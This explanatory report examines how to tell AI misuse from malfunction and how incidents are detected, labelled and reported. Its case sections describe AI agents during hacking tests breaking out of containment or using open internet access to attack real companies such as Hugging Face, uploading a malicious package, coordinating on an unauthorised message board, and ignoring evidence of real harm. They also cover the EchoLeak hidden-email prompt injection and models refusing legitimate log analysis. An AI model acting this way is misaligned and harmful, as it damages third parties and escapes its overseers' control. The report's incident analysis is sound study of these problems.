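A provider that banned every account flagged in the phishing example would remove 95 phishers and 9,999 innocent users, some of whom would lose access to their work. Even a refusal can hurt an innocent user. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had sought mental health support from chatbots described feeling frustrated, insulted and watched when the model seemed to wrongly treat their purpose as risky. They wanted it to ask a clarifying question before refusing.

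The opposite mistake leaves an attacker free to continue. Palma and colleagues point out that each hijacked account they miss stays in the attacker's hands, at the expense of a real business. Detectors sometimes find the evidence and then discount it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* lists 412 malicious skills that one detector, AI-Infra-Guard, failed to catch, and attributes 324 of these misses to findings that the detector had dismissed. (Another 13 were errors in the test's own labels.)

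A company should act against an account when the expected harm from leaving it alone exceeds the expected harm from acting against an innocent user. If acting against an innocent user does harm A and failing to act against a phisher does harm M, the company should act when the probability that the user is a phisher is above A/(A + M). The values of A and M in the next table are invented, and the calculation assumes that each response would stop a phisher.

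| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Cost of leaving a phisher alone | Act if the probability of guilt is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user to confirm their identity | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Hold outgoing messages for a day | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Ban the account | 500 | 500 | 50% |

With these costs, the detector's flag alone (0.9%) would justify an identity check. A flag and a linked address would justify a ban if the signals are independent (90%), but only a one-day hold if they overlap completely (9%). A company can therefore give a mild, easily reversed response to a weak early signal without treating the user as guilty. But a phisher may pass an identity check with stolen documents, which makes mild responses less valuable than the table implies.

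Reasonable people weigh false alarms and missed misuse differently. *Moderation by Interrogation* treats falsely accusing a harmless agent as worse than missing a malicious one. Palma and colleagues are more reluctant to miss a hijacked account, but they keep a human reviewer for some of Meta's larger customers' accounts, where a mistake would do the most damage.

Misdiagnosing the hiring tool's bias can harm both applicants and managers. If the employer blames drift when the cause is a hidden instruction, it will retrain the model but leave the instruction in place. The tool will keep rejecting women, and the retrained model may learn from those rejections. If the employer blames a manager when the cause is drift, an innocent person may lose their job while the model stays skewed. Suspending the tool until the tests are finished protects applicants from both mistakes, but it does not protect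 the manager from a false accusation.

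## Cases in which the signals mislead

The victim of a computer break-in usually has only the traces left on its own systems, which can support a reasonable but wrong explanation. An employer that suspects a problem with its hiring tool, by contrast, can rerun the tool with the old settings and see what changes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an intruder had entered part of its production systems, taken credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and found the break-in by connecting several of them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to a system of autonomous AI agents that took many thousands of separate actions.

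This was correct, but the company also assumed that an attacker had sent the agents. It thought the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, and it reported the case to law enforcement. The intruder had stolen credentials and kept trying new approaches when earlier ones failed, which would ordinarily suggest misuse.

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. According to OpenAI (2026), it had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software weaknesses into working attacks, and had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models were not supposed to have direct internet access. They got out through an unknown flaw in internal software, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and broke in to get them. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as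 a target. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as believing there was "no malicious intent on their part".

Hugging Face could hardly have told from the intrusion alone whether the attack was deliberate. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, argues that attack techniques are the same whether a person or an AI agent is behind them. They also look the same whether or not anyone sent the agent to attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, noticed that the agent had sent every destructive command to the cloud service with a setting that only simulates the result (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). That fits poorly with sabotage, but it is weak evidence of innocence because a careful thief might do the same to avoid setting off an alarm.

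Three matches between the companies' records settled the question, because coincidence could not plausibly explain them all. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual account activity in its research systems that had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

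The mistaken explanation therefore lasted about a week, and it could have lasted much longer if OpenAI had not found the files. OpenAI first announced that its own security team had discovered the activity internally, but its later technical report shows that Hugging Face noticed first. The alert of 19 July came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and was triggered by separate activity against OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the break-in.

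Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face. In late August, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that an investigation by METR had found that about 700 agents took part over six days. It also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

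Hugging Face's own investigators also looked like attackers. They needed a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the first commercial models they tried, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. A company without such a model ready could have lost valuable time because of the refusals.

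### The warnings OpenAI had

The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the event to a malfunction during testing. It does not mention the people who had seen earlier signs of trouble. The next table, based on OpenAI's technical report, counts time from 11 July, when the agents began to compromise Hugging Face's production systems.

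| Date | What people or tools at OpenAI noticed | What happened next | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board | 46 days before |
| 27 June | An agent was scanning the research network | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
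| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the internal software | Staff took it offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | Accounts in the research systems were behaving unusually | Staff stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day | 8 days after |

The June alert was misleading because it had a convincing innocent explanation. The scan was traced to ExploitGym, a hacking test, which seemed to account for it because such tests are supposed to produce hacking. But scanning is about as likely in a test that has gone beyond its limits as in one that is going to plan. It was more useful to check whether the systems under attack belonged to the test. They did not, because the agents were scanning OpenAI's own research network.

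OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to harm Hugging Face, but how much blame the company deserves depends on where its conduct falls in Hoffmann's range from unforeseeable accident to recklessness, which applies equally to an employer with a skewed hiring tool. That depends on whether the staff who let the test continue in June knew that agents had already reached the internet in May.

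OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to an unusual combination of causes: some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their original goal. The first sign had come on 8 May, in a training run, when an agent with no internet access had to complete a spreadsheet from online files and tried to break through the internal software to reach them. Developers can therefore treat impossible tasks as a hazard and look for them before any agent attacks anything.

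### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

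The models then broke into real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

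Hugging Face had noticed its intruder, but the two victims Anthropic could reach in July had detected nothing, even though the earliest of these attacks dated from April. If they had found the traces, they would have seen an outsider exploiting weak passwords and unprotected entry points, as an ordinary criminal might.

The review also missed a case. It relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these tests in August while collecting material for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, about seven months earlier.

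Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, found the same four incidents and identified no others as severe.

Finding the four known incidents again is reassuring, but it is a small test of the method. A scan that missed one incident in five would still have a 41% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the scan, so they were easier to find than an unfamiliar kind would be. They had gone unnoticed for so long partly because Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

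### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had been told they were in a simulation and often repeated this in their written reasoning, so Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real systems believing these were part of the exercise. On 31 August it suggested that the models might have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. In September, about six weeks after the first account, it withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, saying it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what Claude had said.

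After experimenting on the transcripts, Anthropic no longer thought that Mythos 5 had attacked because it falsely believed it was in a simulation. If that belief had been the reason, evidence against it should have made the model stop. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original run and edited what it saw to make a simulation less plausible. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the proof was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual results without the preceding history were also much more likely to recognise a real system. A model's stated reasons can therefore mislead a monitor that relies on them.

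The same method gave different results for the other two models. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so its main error was probably an assumption about what it was allowed to attack. The research model continued the attack in most reruns, so its decision to stop, which had seemed encouraging in July, may have been luck.

The first explanation was more incomplete than false. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. But the open connection cannot explain why models behave differently in the same conditions. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so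 they could behave better on real systems.

The distinction affects the remedy, since closing a connection does not fix a model that disregards evidence of harm. It also affected how the events were reported. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their test environment. Anthropic's models had used a connection that people had left open, while OpenAI's had broken out through a software flaw.

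### Chatbots that repeat the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Chatbots sometimes repeat its claims, and two teams that tested this in 2025 reached different conclusions about the cause.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published its audit in March 2025. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, about 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no information. NewsGuard interpreted the repeated claims as the result of the network deliberately flooding the web with articles so that AI systems would absorb them.

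Five months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok with both broad questions, such as whether the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and very specific ones about claims that few outlets had covered. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most of the answers that referred to those sites treated the material critically.

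Pravda sites appeared mostly in answers to the specific questions, where reliable sources were scarce. If seeding had changed the models in general, the sites should have turned up in answers to both kinds of question. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attributed the pattern to data voids, topics on which a search finds little except unreliable material.

Much of the difference between 33% and 5% probably comes from the prompts. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the falsehood was true or asked for help spreading it, so its figure describes how chatbots handle difficult prompts, not what a typical user would see. The studies are closer on how often chatbots cite the network. NewsGuard found links to Pravda articles in 56 of 450 answers, or about 12%, compared with 8% in the later study.

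Both explanations can be true. A propagandist who wants to reach chatbots would have good reason to write about subjects that nobody else covers. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year, which is strangely high for sites with few human readers. The evidence for data voids concerns why a chatbot repeats a claim, but counting chatbot answers cannot show what the publishers intended.

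An analyst could learn more by asking the same questions with the chatbot's web search turned off. If the false claim disappears, the chatbot was probably finding it online, and publishing reliable articles on the subject might be enough to displace it. If the claim remains, the model may have learned it in training, which is harder to correct.

### Planted images and false reports

Data voids can also make deliberate abuse look like a biased algorithm. Hoffmann describes a Google image search for "Jewish baby stroller" in which the top results showed portable ovens on wheels, an antisemitic reference to the Holocaust. Someone who saw only the results might reasonably have concluded that the search engine had learned a bias from its data.

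The images' source pages suggested a different cause. Google's image search matched the words in a query with the words beside each picture, and antisemitic groups had posted the oven pictures under that label. No such product exists, so it had nothing else to rank. The search engine was working as designed, and once the pictures were online, the harm continued without further effort from anyone.

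Related searches can help distinguish the two explanations, because a general prejudice in the ranking should also affect searches for other Jewish products or customs, while planted labels should affect only the phrase that the groups chose. An analyst could run these searches in minutes, but would first have to suspect that the pages, as well as the algorithm, might be responsible.

Trolls on TikTok filed mass false reports against posts by creators from minority groups, using the platform's ordinary complaints process. Nothing was wrong with any single step, as with the dating apps, where the chats looked like normal role-play. The table gives invented figures for a platform that automatically removes every post with more than a set number of reports.

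| | Targeted creators | Other creators |
|---|---|---|
| Posts published | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts that exceed the limit | 400 | 100 |
| Posts removed automatically | 400 | 100 |
| Posts restored after an appeal | 360 | 20 |

The platform removes 4% of the targeted creators' posts and 1% of the others'. The software applies the same report limit to every creator, so this disparity comes from the number of reports, although it looks like the result of a biased moderation system. If every creator appeals and the reviewers are accurate, 90% of the targeted creators' removals were mistakes, compared with 20% of the others'.

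These figures still do not prove that anyone organised the reports, since many people with the same prejudice could have made them independently. A campaign is much more likely if the same few hundred accounts reported most of the 360 posts, usually within minutes of one another.

Early detection matters here because the harm accumulates. According to Hoffmann, TikTok's penalties become more severe the more often other users flag a creator's posts, even if an appeal finds that a video broke no rules. The creator can eventually lose the account. A successful appeal is therefore a lagging signal. The burst of reports comes earlier, and a platform could prevent the harm by checking where the reports came from before removing the post.

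Hoffmann does not record how long it took to recognise either campaign. Both are misuse, but removing the people responsible would not be enough, because others could exploit the same rule. The platform also has to change how it counts reports, just as a search engine has to decide what to display when it has almost no reliable results.

### Hidden instructions in an email

An AI assistant that can read a person's email may follow instructions that someone else has hidden there. In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs demonstrated such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, and named it EchoLeak. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as a case study.

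In a real attack, a company might first notice that an employee's AI assistant had sent confidential data to an outsider. It might suspect the employee, as in the task-tracker attack that Li and colleagues re-created, or think the assistant had misunderstood a request. It would learn that a third person had written the instruction only when it found the hidden text.

The researchers reached this conclusion immediately because they had written the email themselves, but a company under attack would have to reconstruct events from its records. Ezell and colleagues list what investigators need in order to determine the causes of such incidents, and the next table groups the main items by the question each helps answer.

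| Question | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the user ask for this? | The user's prompts and the system prompt |
| Did the instruction come from outside? | Everything the assistant read, including the full text of the email |
| Did a safeguard miss it? | The inputs and outputs of every filter and other program around the model |
| How did the model handle it? | Intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning |
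| What did the assistant do? | Its replies, each use of a tool, what the tool returned and any errors |
| What could it reach? | Its permissions, its accounts and the state of each tool before and after |
| When did it happen, and in whose session? | Timestamps and identifiers for the user, session and model |
| Had something changed? | Version numbers, settings, system documentation and change logs |

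The first two rows matter most for clearing the employee. If the employee asked only for a summary of the morning's messages, and one of those messages contained an instruction to send out data, the employee is very probably a victim.

The remaining records help explain why the attack worked. The public notices about EchoLeak describe what happened but omit the details an outsider would need to find the cause. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden command from a request by its user, or it may have detected the difference and followed the command anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not determine which, and they could not assess whether Microsoft's repair was adequate. Assessing the repair would require the change logs for Copilot's defences as well as records of the attack.

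Such records may be deleted before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Records of an undetected attack would therefore be kept for only 30 days. If a company learned of a leak after six weeks, the email might still be in the employee's mailbox, but the prompts and the assistant's replies could be gone. Anthropic could investigate its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts.

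The drawback of keeping everything for longer is that a complete log would contain a second copy of the same confidential emails. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing full logs for an initial period, extending that period when an investigation begins, and setting a longer one from the start where an agent handles money or has access to sensitive accounts. They would include only redacted logs in an incident report and let investigators request the rest. If the provider had agreed to store none of a customer's data, investigators would have to rely on whatever the customer had recorded.

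## What incident reports can and cannot warn of

When a company works out why its AI assistant leaked data, or why its hiring tool began to reject more women, its findings could warn everyone else who uses the same system. They might hear of the findings from the company, a regulator or a public database. So far, most of what outsiders can read is in public databases, which get nearly all of it from the news.

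### How the databases collect and label events

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, or about 40 each. Most contributors submit news articles they come across, and human editors then combine the articles about each event. The selection of the 1,460 incidents in the database at that point therefore depended partly on what a small group of people happened to read.

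The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. The OECD said it scanned 150,000 news sources at launch. Software groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some of these are duplicates, because the software matches articles only within a four-day window, while coverage of a death or a lawsuit can go on for years. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends. A search for American cases in 2025 linking chatbots to self-harm returned 77 entries, which Mengesha and colleagues reduced to three separate cases.

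Allmendinger and colleagues merged these two databases with a third, removed the hazards and combined the duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker labels reports from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting incidents itself. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method. A Claude model reads all the reports of an incident, summarises them and chooses labels for the type of risk, who or what caused it, and whether it was intentional. In a second request, the model rates the severity of each kind of harm, using only a structured list of harms because commentary in the original articles had led to mistakes. The tool also stores a short justification for each label so a person can check it.

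### What the intent labels count

The AI Incident Database shows intent labels for 988 incidents.

| Label | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| Other | 12 | 1% |

MIT puts the intentional share at about half on its own tracker, which covers the full database. Both figures could be right if the incidents missing from the smaller count are more often deliberate, which would fit the recent growth in reported scams.

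Neither figure is a count of misuse, because the "intentional" label covers expected outcomes even if nobody wanted to do harm. A second set of labels on the same page gives the main cause as a human in 281 incidents, an AI system in 699 and something else in eight. At least 127 of the 416 "intentional" incidents must therefore have an AI system as their main cause. A third label, for malicious actors and misuse, applies to 283 incidents and is probably a better guide to how many involve a person who meant harm.

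Nobody has published a full test of how accurate the intent labels are. MIT reports that its tool's labels agree with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it hasn't yet published the study behind this. In spot checks, Mylius found that the severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in around 20% of incidents. The best published result is from Allmendinger and colleagues, whose main model's labels agreed almost perfectly with a human coder's on 100 incidents (a kappa of 0.92). Those labels covered the type of risk, who suffered the harm and which companies were involved, which are all easier to find in a news article than a motive.

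Labelling errors that mostly run in one direction could substantially change the measured share of intentional incidents. Wu and Shi's experiment suggested that a language model may overlook malice when nobody has stated a motive. If the labelling model missed 15% of intentional incidents and made no other mistakes, the true number would be about 489 and the share would be 50% instead of 42%. Mylius's tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so an upgrade could also change the measured share from one year to the next unless someone relabels the older incidents.

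### Why scams fill the record and bias does not

In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) used the tracker's labels to compare trends. Reports of malicious use, particularly scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025.

The fall does not mean that AI systems discriminated less that year. Mengesha and colleagues describe six hurdles an event must clear to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and keep a record of it. That record has to reach a person who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition.

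The chances of getting past each hurdle multiply. Suppose a scam has an 80% chance of getting past each of the six hurdles and a case of bias has a 40% chance. About 262 out of 1,000 scams would reach the database, compared with about four out of 1,000 cases of bias. Scams would be 64 times as likely to be recorded, although they are only twice as likely to get past each hurdle.

The example's percentages are invented, but the hiring tool shows why the real ones probably differ in this direction. A scam victim eventually notices that the money has gone, and a fake video of a celebrity makes an easy news story. A woman rejected by the hiring tool has no reason to suspect that it treated her unfairly, and if the employer finds the disparity, it can correct the tool without telling anyone. In a similar example from Mengesha and colleagues, a credit-scoring model penalises people from certain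 postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single borrower can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

Even reports of misuse often lack the detail that would make them useful warnings. More than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involve an unidentified AI developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, the coverage implicates Meta but leaves out the tools used to make them. Such a report can alert the public to a type of scam, but AI providers can't tell from it whether they should check their own accounts.

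The delay between an incident and its report varies. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found an average delay of 170 days for incidents with self-driving cars, though a few very late reports may have inflated this figure. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day. Even a one-day delay is too long to help the victim, so reports are mainly useful as warnings to people who might encounter the same scam or use the same system next.

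### Counting harm against exposure

A rise in incident reports can mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for telling the first two apart.

An analyst begins with a monitoring question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For the hiring tool, the analyst could ask, "Among women who apply to employers that screen applicants with AI, how many does the screening wrongly reject each year?" This precision keeps the analyst from counting rejected applicants one year and lawsuits the next.

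The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements, such as compulsory crash reports, are the best evidence. If there are none, the analyst can combine several partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate.

Suppose reports of harm from a chatbot rise from 100 to 180 in a year, while its uses rise from 1 million to 2.4 million. Reports have grown by 80%, but reported harms per million uses have fallen from 100 to 75. Mengesha and colleagues call this trajectory "mitigating". The next table adds invented figures for the other three trajectories, all starting from 100 harms in 1 million uses.

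| Trajectory | Uses in year two | Harms in year two | Harms per million uses | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | 2.4 million | 360 | 150 | Investigate urgently, perhaps regulate |
| Mitigating | 2.4 million | 180 | 75 | Keep watching in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | 0.5 million | 80 | 160 | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | 0.5 million | 30 | 60 | Continue what seems to be working |

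"Mitigating" can sound too comforting, because in this example 80 more people were harmed than the year before. The classification also assumes that people report the same share of harms each year. If they reported half of the harms in the first year but only 30% in the second, the true numbers would be 200 and 600. Harm per million uses would have risen from 200 to 250, and the correct classification would be "escalating".

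Mengesha and colleagues correctly argue that comparing two periods cancels out any reporting bias that stays constant. But journalists' interest in AI has grown, and Atherton believes this accounts for part of the rise in recorded incidents.

### An estimate for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compared how often a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2024 and in 2025.

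No source gives these numbers directly. The researchers estimated that weekly American chatbot users grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied these figures by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then applied OpenAI's test results for its successive models, which they took to mean that about 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

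| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

By this estimate, chatbots became safer per conversation while total harm grew, so the trajectory is "mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues judged that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. Allowing for this uncertainty, their classifier gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%.

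The direction of the trend is more believable than the totals. OpenAI measured the rates of bad replies in conversations it chose for being challenging, so applying those rates to every conversation about suicide probably overstates the harm. The estimate of 243 million weekly users equals about seven in ten Americans and probably double-counts people who use two chatbots. The evidence for the direction also has a weakness, because it comes largely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. If other companies' chatbots improved less than ChatGPT, the rate fell less than estimated.

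The incident databases gave very different numbers. A language model counted two harms in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described a general problem rather than a single event. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, which measures exposure, not harm. After a person removed duplicates and trend stories, the OECD's monitor showed one harm in 2024 and four in 2025. An analyst could therefore put the harm in 2025 at four, tens of thousands or 4 million, depending on the source and on whether a bad reply itself counts as harm.

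The method has more difficulty with deliberate harm because attackers do not disclose how many people they target, and hardly anyone reports a failed attack. Mengesha and colleagues found both cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassifiable. In biased hiring, exposure is easy to count because employers know exactly how many people applied, but the public record contains very few of the harms.

### Phases borrowed from public health

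Mengesha and colleagues compare two whole periods, so they can miss a sudden rise that reverses within a year. The phase model that Abraham and colleagues published in April 2026 tracks a type of harm month by month. It draws on how health agencies classified the stages of the COVID-19 pandemic when they could not count cases accurately.

The model has six phases. A type of harm starts with no known cases, then occurs rarely, then expands rapidly. If nobody controls it, it settles at a persistently high level (endemic and unmitigated). Effective safeguards can reduce it to a lower level (endemic and mitigated) and finally to rare cases. Each phase has matching responses, from closer monitoring at the start to compulsory reporting and audits once a harm is spreading.

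To identify the phase, a program adjusts the number of incidents for late reports, exposure and media attention, and then looks for lasting changes in the adjusted count. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year, so Abraham and colleagues could check how well news reports identify the phase. They applied the same classification rules to the AI Incident Database and to the compulsory reports. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, barely better than the 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062).

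Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should decide the phase, with incident counts as one piece of evidence. Using only the database's articles and their own knowledge of the industry, the researchers identified when the main companies started and stopped driving in California. Two of these dates matched important changes in the collision reports. This is encouraging, but it was not a blind test because they had already analysed those reports.

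The second case, deepfakes, has no compulsory reports to check against. The number of incidents surged in 2023, but after the adjustments the lasting change appeared in March 2022. The analysis used data up to September 2025, so it does not show that anyone could have recognised the change in 2022 and gained a year of extra warning. The analysis also measured exposure indirectly, using the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub.

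The deepfake case also needed a human decision. The program's full rule set classed the latest period as endemic and mitigated, but Abraham and colleagues preferred "unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to produce a lasting reduction in deepfakes. Policymakers would probably respond quite differently to the two labels.

### Who has to report, and how fast

Compulsory reports could provide better data than news coverage, but as of December 2026 the laws requiring them apply to few companies and few events.

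| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | Usually 15 days | Probably no effect on hiring tools until 2 December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
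| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The state | 72 hours | Starts in early 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | The state | 72 hours | Starts in early 2027 |

As adopted in 2024, Article 73 shortens the reporting deadline to ten days after a death, and to two days after a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 72 also requires monitoring of high-risk systems once they are in use. Measure 3.5 of the EU's code of practice is a similar provision for general-purpose models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither provision specifies how to analyse the data.

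The delay for hiring tools comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for a listed group of uses. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes recruitment and credit scoring in that group. Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter, cover only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The two articles therefore probably won't apply to any recruitment tools before 2 December 2027.

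One part of the package starts sooner. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 December 2026 as the start of a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. These include the "nudify" apps that Hoffmann classes as harm by design.

The American laws define narrowly what developers must report. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, judge that none of the recent cases in which AI agents broke out of their tests clearly met that definition, and that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such cases. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then sent the message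 to a general public inbox, and later apologised.

The European definition is wider, but lawyers disagree about what it covers. A "serious incident" must lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta doubt that the break-in at Hugging Face qualifies. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding.

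OpenAI has reported incidents unevenly. It reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It also filed a report after its agents took over a German website (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026), although *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) found that the event did not clearly fit the legal definition of a serious incident. The company filed no formal report for another incident, known as RubyGems (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). That it had to ask how many suggests it did not have a complete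 set of reports.

### Phishing, an election and a hiring tool under these rules

The case for reporting is stronger for the Russian espionage group that used AI agents for phishing than for most phishers, because the group got into organisations' mail records and its targets included European ministries. If the AI Office applied the Commission's guidance, it might expect the AI provider to report the breach under Article 55. The provider would probably not have to report an ordinary campaign that steals a few hundred passwords. A company whose mailboxes were copied might have to notify a data protection authority, but that notice would describe the stolen data and might not mention AI.

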